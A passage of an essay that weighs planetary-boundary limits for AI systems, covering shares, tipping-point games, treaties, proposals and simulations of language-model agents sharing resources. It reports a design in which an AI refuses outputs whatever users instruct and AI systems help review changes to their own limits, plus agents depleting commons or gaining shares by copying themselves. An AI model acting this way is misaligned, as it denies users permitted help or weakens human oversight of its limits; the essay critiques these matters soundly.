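| Past use: everyone cuts by the same percentage | 1.50 | 0.19 |
| Ability to pay: cuts in proportion to income | −1.15 | 0.29 |

Equal shares would let the poor country use 50% more nitrogen than it does now, while dividing by past use would cut its already low use by more than 60%. Under the last rule, the rich country would have to stop using nitrogen and also pay for cuts abroad. Dividing by need would give different figures, depending on whether need is measured by population, soil quality or something else.

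Each rule also gives people a reason to change the facts it relies on. If shares follow past use, a farmer who expects a limit has a reason to spread more fertiliser before the baseline year. If every farm gets the same share, a farmer can double his by registering his land as two farms. An AI system that can copy itself could very easily gain extra shares if each agent got one, so shares should go to people or land and not to agents.

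A country's share also depends on what counts as its use. Farmers in Ohio may lose phosphorus growing soybeans that feed pigs in Europe. They can control their runoff but have little say in what Europeans eat. The EEA counts such pressure where people consume the product, wherever the damage occurs. To do this, it had to fit the planetary boundaries to the available trade data, so it replaced the limit on nitrogen fixed with a limit of 28.5 million tonnes on nitrogen lost from farms.

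Even the amount of carbon dioxide to be divided is in dispute. According to *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets*, the world can still emit about five times its 2024 emissions if it is to limit warming to 1.5°C, or 25 times if the limit is 2°C. Studies of fair national targets reach widely different results, and countries haven't agreed who should make the additional cuts. In *Climate Fairness and Growth*, Hale, Halling and colleagues (2026) calculate shares for 162 countries based on equal cumulative emissions per person. This gives countries with high past emissions smaller shares, whereas division by past use would give them larger ones.

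Finally, some actors will ignore their shares. Suppose 30 of the hundred farms add 0.001 each, while the other 70 keep to 0.0004. The total is 0.058, and the lake is lost. If the 70 cut their loads to 0.0002 each, the total falls to 0.044 and the water can stay clear, but they are then doing far more than their fair share to make up for their neighbours. An agent that only kept to a fixed share would not make these extra cuts, and the lake would be lost. An agent that had to protect the lake whatever others did would make them, but the 30 could exploit this by polluting even more.

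### Games with known and unknown thresholds

Fear of a tipping point may persuade people to do their part even when no one checks. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, plus €20 that could only go towards losses. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

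If everyone buys 15 chips, each student ends with €32.50. If nobody buys any, each ends with €16. A student who buys none while the others each buy 15 saves €6, but the total falls to 135 and he ends with €22.75. So a student who trusts the others to buy their chips does best by buying his own. Barrett, who worked out the theory behind the games, wrote that in this situation nature "herself enforces an agreement". Before buying, the students could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

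Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss. Ten of the 20 knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded. The other two groups each failed because one person bought far fewer chips than promised.

The other 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. The best plan for a group was to buy all 200. But each expensive chip lowered the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the buyer. Including the 5-cent payment, the buyer got back 20 cents for each €1 chip, while the group as a whole gained €2. These groups bought fewer than 80 chips on average. All 20 suffered the disaster, which was certain for 16 of them and at least 80% likely for the other four. Their members had proposed an average target of about 167 chips per group and pledged about 16 chips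 each, but bought about eight each.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, examined how narrow the range has to be. If it is ten chips wide, a player who withholds one expensive chip from the safe total adds ten percentage points to the risk, an expected loss of €1.50. He saves only 95 cents, so he has a reason to buy the chip. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is 75 cents, and he is better off keeping his money. The expected loss and the saving are equal at a width of about 16 chips. The students behaved much as this predicts. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe, and the others had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, no group avoided it.

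Countries meet more than once, so a repeated game may be a better model. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six contribute over ten rounds. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had an average 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Those that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance, partly because a threshold that could be near zero might be met by luck. When a warning halfway through narrowed the range to $108–132, the chance was 61%, but with ten groups per version the difference could easily be random. A vaguer warning didn't help.

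Repeated rounds also raise again the question of how much each player should contribute. In an earlier experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, the software made three players contribute the maximum for three rounds while three others contributed nothing. Once the players could choose, those who had contributed nothing still contributed much less than the others. When players could announce their intended contributions, the richer ones could offer to make up the difference, and groups avoided disaster much more often.

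These results are discouraging for planetary boundaries that lie inside a wide range of uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg applied their model to the original range for carbon dioxide, 350 to 550 parts per million. It suggests that countries might agree that 350 is best, propose a weaker target, pledge less than that target requires and do even less than they pledged. The range is now half as wide but still leaves a lot of uncertainty. Setting the boundary at the safe end, like telling the students to aim for 200 chips, doesn't solve the problem, because everyone knows that 351 parts per million is hardly more dangerous than 350.

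But how wide a range of uncertainty people can tolerate depends on how much they stand to lose. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, they would have had a reason to cooperate with any range narrower than about 158 chips, including the range from 100 to 200. The experiments suggest that uncertainty about the position of a threshold damages cooperation more than uncertainty about the harm beyond it, but they don't prove that scientists must locate the ice sheets' threshold to within 10%.

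Fear of crossing a threshold can't help actors cooperate where no threshold exists, as is probably true of nitrogen. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants cooperated more when they faced even an uncertain threshold than when they faced none. This gives campaigners an awkward incentive to describe every boundary as a threshold.

An AI system that treated its share as an absolute constraint would not weigh 20 cents against a euro, so it would keep to its share even when exceeding it would earn more. But the governments and companies that choose such constraints would still face the students' problem, because each would prefer strict limits on the others' systems and a loose one on its own.

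### Ozone, acid rain and cod

Countries have solved this problem at least once, for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases chiefly responsible for destroying ozone. In the 1980s a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required industrial countries to halve their use from 1986 levels, so each country's share depended on its past use. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per head got ten more years to comply, and a fund later helped pay for their switch to substitutes.

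Within a few years, governments had agreed to phase out CFCs almost entirely. This made allocation much easier, because there was almost no CFC use left to divide among countries. Governments only had to settle the timetable and who would pay. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. As Barrett and Dannenberg explain, if a country loses more from such restrictions than it gains by polluting, it will want to join so long as it expects others to join too. The students had the same kind of incentive when they knew the threshold.

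A ban also makes cheating easier to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Researchers used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. They could not have done this if every country had still had a large legal allowance. The healing of the ozone layer does prove, as Caesar and Rockström say, that people can defend planetary limits together, but it was an unusually favourable case.

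A limit on acid rain was harder to divide because the damage depends on where the pollution lands. European countries mapped critical loads, the most acid or nitrogen that an ecosystem is thought to be able to receive each year without significant harm. A thin soil on granite can take much less acid than a soil on limestone. The countries then used computer models to estimate how much of each country's pollution fell on each part of the map, and to look for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet the targets.

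Governments used these results to negotiate national ceilings, first for sulphur in 1994 and then for several pollutants in 1999. Because protecting every ecosystem would have cost too much, they aimed in 1994 to close only about 60% of the gap between sulphur deposition and the critical loads. In 1999 they settled for weaker ceilings than the model-based recommendations.

Europe's sulphur emissions have fallen by more than 80% since 1980. The treaties account for only part of this decline, since heavy industry in eastern Europe also collapsed and many power stations switched from coal to gas. The treaties were much less effective at reducing nitrogen, which still exceeds critical loads across more than half the area of Europe's ecosystems. Most of the sulphur came from large chimneys that inspectors could measure and owners could fit with filters. Much of the nitrogen is ammonia from manure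 on millions of farms, and these small sources were the hardest to control, as they were in the Maumee's watershed.

From 1977 Canada controlled most of the cod fishing grounds off Newfoundland and Labrador, set a total catch each year and divided it among fleets. European vessels overfished just outside Canadian waters, but the main mistake was setting the total too high. Canada aimed to take about a fifth of the fishable cod each year, and later estimates showed that the fleets had been taking at least twice that proportion, so most of them could keep within their quotas and still destroy the stock.

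Scientists could not count cod directly, so they relied partly on how much trawlers caught for a given effort. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that this measure can stay high until just before a crash, because technology improves and some fish crowd together as their numbers fall. Both happened with the cod. By the end of the 1980s, scientists had sharply lowered their estimates. Meeting the government's target for 1989 would have meant a catch of about 125,000 tonnes, but the fisheries minister, under pressure to protect jobs, allowed 235,000.

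Canada closed the fishery in July 1992, when the spawning stock had fallen to around 1% of its former size. Unusually cold water had probably contributed to the decline. Some 30,000 people lost their work. The closure was supposed to last two years, but the government didn't lift it until 2024, when it allowed a catch of 18,000 tonnes.

The number of sources explains the different outcomes for sulphur and ammonia, but not the collapse of the cod, since Canada knew who held its quotas. The cod limit failed because nobody could count the fish directly and the total allowed catch left no margin for error. Lake Erie's phosphorus is easy to measure, but it comes from thousands of farms that have no enforceable shares. For the ozone layer, a limit of zero left the largest possible margin, and trade restrictions gave countries a reason to comply. These cases are too few to show which condition matters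 most, especially since falling coal use also helped reduce sulphur and cold water also harmed the cod.

Governments could divide a nitrogen limit among the few hundred factories that make ammonia for fertiliser, instead of among hundreds of millions of farms. The ozone treaty took a similar approach by restricting the production and trade of CFCs without regulating the millions of people who used spray cans and refrigerators. A limit on factories would not cover the nitrogen that soybeans and other legumes take from the air, which the EEA puts at about 40 million tonnes a year, half as much as the fertiliser industry fixes.

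## Proposals and experiments that apply planetary limits to AI

The largest AI models run in a limited number of data centres, which are a bottleneck like the fertiliser factories. Some proposals would limit what those data centres use. Others would set ecological aims for the people who develop and deploy AI, or make an AI system refuse any request that would breach a planetary boundary. Most of the evidence on whether AI systems can keep a shared total within a limit comes from simulations, in which the systems catch fish, draw on a battery or set the world's carbon price.

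### Limiting what AI uses

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, suggest capping data centres' electricity use or limiting their computation with "compute budgets". They also suggest taxes high enough that a resource-intensive application is worth running only if it brings a proportionate benefit, though a tax, unlike a cap, would leave total use uncertain.

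The main argument for a cap is that efficiency alone hasn't reduced total electricity use. According to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Constraining the Technosphere* (Rogers, 2026), the electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by a factor of ten or more each year, yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The agency expects their use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity.

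A cap on AI's consumption is easy to check with a meter, but it doesn't restrict what people use AI for. A system that buys fertiliser for a thousand farms needs very little electricity, yet it could add to the runoff that feeds algal blooms in Lake Erie. If AI becomes more efficient and the electricity per task falls tenfold, a data centre under the same cap can run that system for ten times as many farms.

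The direct carbon footprint is also modest. If gas supplied all 950 terawatt-hours, at roughly 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, data centres would emit about 0.4 billion tonnes a year, or 1% of human emissions. These emissions are worth limiting, but AI's influence on the other 99% could easily matter more.

### Aims for developers and governments

Gaffney and colleagues proposed the "Earth alignment" principle in 2025 to steer that wider influence. The Beijer Institute's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* (2025) lists its three criteria. The development and use of AI should:

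- speed up the move to sustainable production and consumption in ways that respect planetary boundaries, or at least not obstruct it;
- give people fair access to AI tools for sustainability and prevent the concentration of power;
- foster social trust and access to reliable information.

Governments and bodies such as the United Nations would label a system "high" or "unacceptable" risk if it clearly threatened the Earth's stability. Companies would report the environmental and social effects of their AI.

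The weakest step is deciding which systems those labels apply to. A general-purpose model may help one engineer design a wind farm and another find oil, and nobody can add up the effects of a billion such conversations. Even a harmful system may contribute too little to count as a clear threat, like a single farm on the Maumee. The fallback also makes the first criterion much weaker, because a system can then meet it without doing anything for the environment.

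In *Position*, María Pérez-Ortiz (2026), a computer scientist at University College London, proposes that developers investigate such effects before they build anything, an approach called planet-centred AI. Developers would map the system they are about to change, including its feedbacks and the people affected. They would write down how the AI's output should change decisions and what could go wrong, and compare the AI with simpler remedies and with doing nothing. After release, they would monitor the wider effects and withdraw or change the AI system if it crossed warning levels set in advance. The requirements are most demanding for "wicked" problems, in which people disagree about the aim and don't understand the system well.

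Pérez-Ortiz's example of self-driving cars shows why this is useful. One estimate is that automation cuts a car's operating emissions by 21%. About 27% more travel would cancel that saving, and estimates of the increase in travel range from 2% to 47%. Someone who tested only the car would miss the extra travel. But a developer who followed the whole procedure would still not know whether self-driving cars raise or lower emissions. Pérez-Ortiz acknowledges that sound evaluation of such problems is an open challenge.

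She also predicts that, in wicked settings, AI optimised for narrow objectives is more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. The prediction is reasonable and falsifiable, but testing it would require an agreed measure of instability, which doesn't yet exist.

Pérez-Ortiz argues that AI safety research, though essential, deals with "a different class of risks". It examines whether a system pursues the intended objective and stays under control, whereas she is concerned with what happens when people deploy obedient systems on a large scale. The fertiliser buyer supports her point, because it does just what the farmers want and would pass a test of obedience. But she separates the two kinds of risk too sharply. Safety researchers have worried about harmful side effects for at least a decade, and some now study what groups of AI agents do to a shared resource. They seem to lack measurements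 of these harms more than concern about them.

O'Neill and colleagues propose a more definite aim, based on the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut". The Doughnut's outer edge is the set of planetary boundaries, and its inner edge is a set of minimum social standards, such as enough food and education. They want AI to "satisfice", or meet all these thresholds at once, without trading one for another or pursuing any single goal to the extreme. They find it harder to imagine a catastrophe from an AI told to get humanity into the Doughnut than from one told to maximise economic output.

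This aim is attractive because an AI could eventually achieve it and stop, whereas a maximiser always has a reason to take more. But humanity is a long way outside the Doughnut, as people have crossed seven planetary boundaries and billions lack essentials. The AI would therefore have an enormous task before it could stop, and the thresholds wouldn't restrict how it went about it.

The Doughnut also does not rank one failure against another. O'Neill and colleagues sketch a scenario in which AI improves health and education and reduces land clearing and nutrient pollution, but worsens unemployment, inequality, climate change and water use. The Doughnut shows this mixture of effects clearly but does not determine whether it is acceptable.

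O'Neill and colleagues doubt that AI can serve such aims in an economy devoted to growth. They propose turning the leading AI companies into non-profit or public bodies and changing the goal of the economy. These changes are a far larger undertaking than limiting phosphorus in a river, so the resource caps look like the most practical part of their programme.

### A system that refuses

Rogers wants ecological limits inside the AI system. His design, Biosphere Sentinel, would refuse to produce any output that crosses a planetary boundary, deepens an existing breach or raises the risk of irreversible change. It works in four steps:

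1. A language model drafts an answer.
2. A translation layer picks out the actions that the answer proposes and writes them as logical statements.
3. Z3, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together, compares them with the encoded limits.
4. If Z3 finds a violation, the system refuses, whatever the user's instructions.

During training, a separate reward would steer the model's choices among permitted answers. It scores each answer in eight areas, with the largest weights, 0.24 each, on biodiversity and cleaning up pollution.

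Biosphere Sentinel is an untested design. Rogers says he has not shown it working in deployment, and the project's first phase only puts test questions to an unmodified language model.

Its weakest step is the translation. Z3 checks logic reliably, but if the translation layer records "grow maize every year on the lower fields" as a change of crop and leaves out the extra fertiliser, Z3 won't detect the problem. Rogers says the layer's accuracy and resistance to deliberate deception still need testing. Z3 also can't predict a plan's effects by itself. It can establish that 900 tonnes is more than 860, but to establish that a plan would send 900 tonnes down the Maumee, someone must supply a model of the river, as Safeguarded AI requires.

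The problem of scale would remain even with a perfect model of the river. Rogers criticises the usual method of training AI on human ratings because no rater can judge what one answer would do if a model repeated it millions of times. The same objection applies to his own rule. The world is over its nitrogen limit, so, as with the farms on the Maumee, the system would have to either refuse fertiliser advice to every farmer or give it to all of them. A farmer it refused could also ask another model.

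The design also ranks the biosphere's integrity above human survival needs. Rogers defends this ranking by arguing that people depend on the biosphere. That is a strong argument against letting the biosphere collapse, but it only weakly supports refusing a little extra nitrogen during a famine.

Changing one of the refusal rules would require a review by three collaborators. In his announcement, *An Ecological Constitution for Artificial Intelligence*, Rogers names Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as his collaborators. If they are also the reviewers, AI systems would have a say in changing the limits that bind them.

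### Language models with a shared resource

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 would conserve a shared resource without a rule. In each run, four copies of one model acted as households that shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. The reserve could hold 60 kilowatt-hours and refilled fastest when half full. The researchers told each household to keep its own electricity running and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone. They did not state a safe level or ask the households to cooperate, and the households could not communicate.

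After using their own daytime surplus, the four households together still needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round. The researchers kept this figure fixed and varied how fast the reserve refilled. All three models kept the reserve healthy when it could replace at least 11 kilowatt-hours a round, but ran it down when it could replace only 10 or 9.17. In the scarcest condition, the reserve averaged 39–58% below its half-full level, depending on the model. The households then needed more expensive power from the grid, and the reserve lost capacity.

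Avoiding this would have taken little restraint. The shortfall in the scarcest condition was 1.83 kilowatt-hours a round, or less than 5% of each household's night-time demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely selfish households would do. If they valued each round's service 5% less than the previous round's, they would preserve the reserve. With a 10% discount, they would deplete it about as badly as the worst of the language models did. So the models behaved as if they discounted the future, though they had not been instructed to.

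This experiment is good evidence that a warning and a long-term interest don't guarantee restraint. The agents had no threshold constraint, so the experiment didn't test one. A rule limiting each household to 2.29 kilowatt-hours from the half-full reserve would have kept withdrawals within what the reserve could replace. The models were also much less capable than the best models of late 2026. More capable models may do better, but earlier studies found that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation.

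In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents fish one lake for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each harvest doubled, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needed seven fish a round or it would use up its savings and starve. In some runs, the agents could also propose laws, written as short programs, and pass them by majority vote. Rehm ran each version 40 times, using eight models from four companies.

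| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Need of five agents | Nobody starved, without laws | Nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Declining to bare shortage | 32.5 at the end | 35 | 5% | 5% |
| Declining to severe shortage | 28 at the end | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain in the abundant lake could be due to chance, since it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The results in the other rows are discouraging. Catch limits were the most common kind of proposal, but only about a third of them passed. In the most severe shortage, the lake could feed only four of the five agents, so the group had to find food elsewhere or lose a member. A starting treasury of 100 fish raised the success rate there from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly because the agents shared the fish and kept all five members.

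The form of the ballot also strongly affected the outcome. Rehm held repeated votes on a law that removed one agent. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in some later round. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal when explaining their votes, so they had not overlooked it. A group of AI agents may therefore accept a limit more readily before anyone knows whose share it will cut, and whoever designs the ballot has considerable power over the result.

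Rehm adapted the lake from GovSim, a game that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, in which most of their groups of language models failed to preserve the stock. *Theory of Scene* (2026) says the stock starts at up to 100 units and collapses below 5. Five agents can take 10 units each per round from a full lake forever, but if they take 11 each, the stock is gone in the fourth round. Piatti and colleagues found that groups did better when told that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount, a hint quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). Telling agents the limit can therefore help even if nothing enforces it.

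Unequal power seems to make restraint harder. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents shared a pool of $120 that would collapse if it fell below $12. Agents with equal power kept it nearly full, but when some had power over the others, it collapsed earlier and more often.

These resources recover far more easily than a shallow lake. In GovSim, a stock of 10 returns to 100 in four rounds if everyone stops fishing. In the phosphorus model, a lake can meet its limit when it is already too late to save, so an agent has to act before anything looks wrong. The energy reserve is a little more like the lake, since it refills slowly when nearly empty and deep discharge damages it. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) uses a less predictable game, Port of Mars, in which five players maintain a shared habitat without knowing which mishaps are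 coming.

### Steering a model of the world

Other experiments let an AI manage a simulated climate and economy directly. *GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026) connected several AI and search methods to GCAM, a large model of the world's energy, land, water, economy and climate. Each method set a worldwide carbon price every five years from 2025 to 2060, aiming for at most 2°C of warming at the end. A GPT-5.6 agent with three attempts per trial met the target in six to eight of ten trials, depending on the version of the task. A conventional search algorithm with 24 attempts met it in all ten.

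When a limit is only one consideration among several, a system that always misses it can score better than one that usually meets it. The score here combined penalties for warming, cost, inequality and rising electricity prices, and missing the 2°C target did not rule a plan out. A neural network trained on a simplified model set the carbon price to zero every time and always missed the target, scoring −0.85. The GPT-5.6 agent usually met the target but scored worse, at about −1.0.

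However, the temperatures are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues found faults in the software, and leaving out a faulty check changed one plan's final reading from −0.66°C to 1.96°C. They conclude that only new runs on corrected software can show which plans and methods work. A search that rewards low temperatures will also tend to find plans for which the model's readings are wrongly low, and some of the apparently best plans had readings below zero.

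The earlier work used far simpler models. *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019) used a model with three variables, which were carbon, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. Kittel and colleagues had already applied viability theory to this model. Each simulated year, an agent could slow economic growth, favour renewable energy, do both or do neither. It learned by trial and error over up to 10,000 runs, and a run ended as soon as carbon rose too high or output fell too low.

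The agent found paths that stayed within both limits for good, although this was impossible according to the earlier viability calculation. The agent's reward determined where those paths led. When it earned points for its distance from the limits, it reached a state that stayed safe without management. When it earned a point for each year within the limits, it sometimes settled in a backwater, where a fossil-fuelled economy stayed just within the limits but needed management forever.

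In a second model, with seven variables, the agent at first did nothing between years 20 and 60 and then broke the carbon limit after year 100. It learned to act early only after many more runs. This is encouraging evidence that an agent can learn foresight, but the agent learned it by repeatedly wrecking a simulated Earth.

The carbon limit was also lenient. It allowed 345 billion tonnes of carbon in the air above the preindustrial amount, or about 440 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Runs started at around 240 billion tonnes, well below that limit. With the planetary boundary of 350 parts per million, or about 150 billion tonnes, every run would have ended as soon as it began. The experiment therefore doesn't show how to return to safe levels after crossing the boundary, as the world already has.

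*Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) put several agents in the three-variable model, each with its own economy but sharing one atmosphere. When all the agents were rewarded for staying away from the limits, groups of six or eight reached the sustainable state in more than 90% of runs. Pairs succeeded much less often if one agent pursued only its own economic output, and an agent that pursued carbon emissions could defeat the other's efforts. Shielding one agent's economy from climate damage had a similar effect. That agent earned more, but the pair succeeded less often.

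An agent in these models usually has complete and exact readings, but Strnad and colleagues also tested agents with missing or inaccurate ones. An agent that could see only population, capital and renewable knowledge eventually did about as well as one that could see all seven variables. Random errors in the readings did more harm, and could severely reduce performance. In both tests, the simulation still used the true values to determine when the agent had crossed a limit. Nobody has the true values for Lake Erie or the Earth, so an inspector has to rely on imperfect measurements too.

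## Six cases judged under both kinds of constraint

Even an AI system with perfect readings could stay within every limit and still do serious harm, depending on what the limits cover. The case for threshold constraints rests on four premises:

1. People harm ecosystems mainly through shared stocks and flows, such as the air, rivers and fish populations.
2. Scientists can measure these stocks and flows.
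3. Scientists can set limits on them before serious harm occurs.
4. Such limits can bind the actions of a single agent.

If all four are true, threshold constraints protect ecosystems that membrane constraints leave exposed.

### Ploughs, chainsaws and nets

The first premise is doubtful as stated. Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, ranked five causes of biodiversity loss. They screened 45,162 studies and used only the 163 that compared at least two of the causes, so that a cause couldn't rank highly just because more people had studied it. Changes in land and sea use came first, followed by direct exploitation, such as fishing and logging, and then pollution. Climate change and invasive species had done significantly less damage than the top two.

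Most of the damage from farming, logging and fishing happens at the site, and much of it pierces membranes. A membrane constraint that covered plants and animals would therefore have prevented much of the past damage, but also most farming.

Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the ranking. Climate change came second in the sea, and pollution came second in fresh water. The studies also measure past effects, and Jaureguiberry and colleagues think climate change is probably the fastest-growing threat. Some exploitation fits the premise anyway, since a fish population is a shared stock and a catch limit is a threshold constraint.

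It is safer to say that people often harm ecosystems through shared stocks and flows. With that premise, the argument supports threshold constraints for lakes and coral reefs, but not for every ecosystem that people can bulldoze.

### The verdicts

In these cases, the membrane constraint covers people, animals and plants, and an agent is responsible only for the membranes it pierces itself. The global threshold constraint consists of the nine planetary boundaries, and every country or company has a share of each limit. A good rule would prevent the harm in the first five cases and allow the cull in the sixth.

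| Case | Premise tested | Membrane constraint | Global threshold constraint | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small inputs enrich a lake | 4 | Permits it | Limits the world total, but not the amount reaching this lake | Same as the threshold constraint |
| A mine destroys a plant's only population | 1 | Forbids digging up the plants, but not clearing the land around them | Permits it within a country's share | Same as the membrane constraint |
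| A plantation replaces natural forest of equal area | 2 | Forbids it, along with all other felling | Permits it | Forbids all felling |
| Aerosols cool the planet while carbon dioxide stays high | 3 | Permits it | Permits it, but the carbon dioxide and ocean limits remain broken | Same as the threshold constraint |
| An agent cuts emissions by depriving people of food | 4 | Permits it | Permits it and may reward it | Permits it |
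| People cull an invasive mammal to save an island's birds | 1 | Forbids it | Permits it | Forbids it |

### Harm that a world total doesn't show

For **the lake**, the argument works well if the lake has its own limit and each farm has a share of it. A global limit is much less useful. The planetary boundary for mined phosphorus is 6.2 million tonnes a year. If 0.04% of that reached the Maumee, it would use up the river's annual target. An agent that bought fertiliser for farms on several continents could keep to its share of the world total and still spread far too much in one watershed. So the fourth premise is true here only if someone has set a limit for the place where the harm occurs.

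**The plant** has a real counterpart in Tiehm's buckwheat, a low-growing desert herb with a single population in Nevada. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2022) listed it as endangered and designated 910 acres as critical habitat. According to Solis, in *Judge upholds BLM approval of Rhyolite Ridge lithium mine*, the plant grows on 10 acres of soil rich in lithium and boron, and the company Ioneer plans an open-pit mine that would disturb about 191 acres of the habitat. A federal judge upheld the government's approval in March 2026, and conservation groups appealed in April (Northey, 2026, *Groups appeal ruling that favors Nevada lithium mine*). The groups say the mine threatens the plant with extinction, but the judge accepted the government's finding that it would not cause "unnecessary or undue degradation". This case assumes the groups are right.

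The harm doesn't pass through any shared stock or flow, and it would barely change the extinction rate. Biologists have described roughly two million species, so losing one of them adds 0.5 extinctions per million species-years to a single year's rate, or 0.005 to an average over a century. The limit is 10. Estimates of the current rate are far too rough to show such a change. The 2015 figures in *Environmental sustainability of European production and consumption assessed against planetary boundaries* range from 100 to 1,000.

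This limit allows about 20 extinctions a year among the described species, so dividing it equally per person would entitle the United States to wipe out roughly one species every 15 months. A stricter rule could forbid any extinction while the world is over the limit, but the buckwheat would then lose its protection once people had saved enough other species to bring the world back within the limit. Shares make sense for phosphorus, because one tonne is interchangeable with another, but not for species.

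The planetary boundary for climate change might even count in favour of the mine. Lithium is used in electric car batteries, so an agent trying to bring down carbon dioxide has a reason to dig it up.

A membrane constraint would stop the agent from digging up the plants, but not from mining all around them and removing the connected pollinator habitat that the Fish and Wildlife Service considers essential. It would also protect the last population of buckwheat no more than it protects a common plant like the dandelion.

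**The plantation** case tests whether scientists are measuring the right thing. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* gives the forest limits as a percentage of potential forest area, with a minimum of 85% in the tropics. Suppose a tropical region could hold 10,000 square kilometres of forest and has 8,600 left, all of it natural. A company fells 2,000 and plants the same area with eucalyptus. If any tree cover is mapped as forest, measured forest cover stays at 86%, although natural forest has fallen to 66%.

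The same source also lists a limit on intact land, and a plantation would not count as intact. That limit is only 50–60%, so it would permit this felling too, but it would restrict what the company could clear next. The second premise therefore still holds, because people can measure the loss, but only with a variable that distinguishes a forest from a plantation.

A membrane constraint correctly forbids felling the natural forest here, because felling any tree violates it. But it would also forbid felling the eucalyptus later to let the natural forest return.

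### Cooling the planet without removing the carbon

**The aerosol case** tests whether staying within a limit prevents serious harm. One proposal is to spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. People have raised radiative forcing by 3.1 watts per square metre, so enough particles to offset 2.1 would bring it back to its planetary boundary of 1.0, with carbon dioxide still at 426 parts per million.

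The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) reports robust evidence that globally coordinated spraying could lower the average temperature and so reduce sea-level rise and the risk of wildfires. But carbon dioxide would keep acidifying the sea. Global rainfall would also decrease more than if the same cooling came from reducing greenhouse gases, and changes in rainfall could get worse in some regions that nobody can yet identify.

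Bossy, Ciais and colleagues (2025), in *Spaces of anthropogenic CO2 emissions compatible with climate boundaries*, estimated how much aerosols would help in staying within climate limits. They set four limits of their own, on warming, ocean acidification, the rate of sea-level rise and the loss of Arctic sea ice. They then ran 1,500 versions of a simple climate model to reflect what scientists don't know about the climate. For each set of conditions, they calculated the share of versions in which at least one emissions path stayed within the limits. When a path has to meet all four limits and emissions peak in 2035, that share is 1% without aerosols and 63% with them.

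Aerosol cooling helps much less with the acidification limit than with the other three. With up to 2 watts per square metre of cooling, emissions could peak in 2036 instead of 2030 and still meet the acidification limit in two-thirds of the versions. Bossy and colleagues think even this may be too optimistic. Their test is also easy to pass, because a version counts as safe if it has just one workable path, whether or not anyone would follow it.

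An agent with only a temperature limit could treat spraying aerosols to cool the planet as a complete solution. An agent with all nine planetary boundaries could not, because the limits for carbon dioxide and ocean acidification would still be broken. The nine boundaries don't forbid spraying, except perhaps when it is done in only one hemisphere, which could push the difference in haze between the hemispheres, now 0.06, past its limit of 0.10. The Royal Society warns that some schemes, including spraying in one hemisphere, could cause large changes in tropical rainfall.

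The larger gap concerns time, because the climate would return to roughly its unsprayed state within one or two decades if the spraying stopped. During the spraying, the planet would be in what Heitzig and colleagues call a backwater, within its limits only as long as someone keeps managing it. *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone, ultraviolet radiation, and climate*, a 2024 update from a United Nations panel, warns that either starting or stopping the spraying could threaten biodiversity, because organisms may not adapt to such sudden changes.

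Hueholt, Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Speed of environmental change frames relative ecological risk in climate change*, compared two simulated spraying schemes, one of which began ten years later than the other. They measured how fast bands of a given temperature move across the planet, which is roughly how fast a species has to move to stay in its climate. Where the spraying held the temperature steady, this speed was statistically indistinguishable from its preindustrial level. Where the spraying began late and cooled the planet quickly, the speed over land exceeded that level. A limit on temperature alone would hardly distinguish the two schemes, because they aim for similar temperatures. The third premise would need a boundary on how fast the planet warms or cools to cover this case, and none of the nine planetary boundaries limits that.

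A membrane constraint hardly applies to spraying. People would inhale the particles through ordinary breathing, and a farmer whose rains failed could not claim a breach.

### Meeting the limits by starving people

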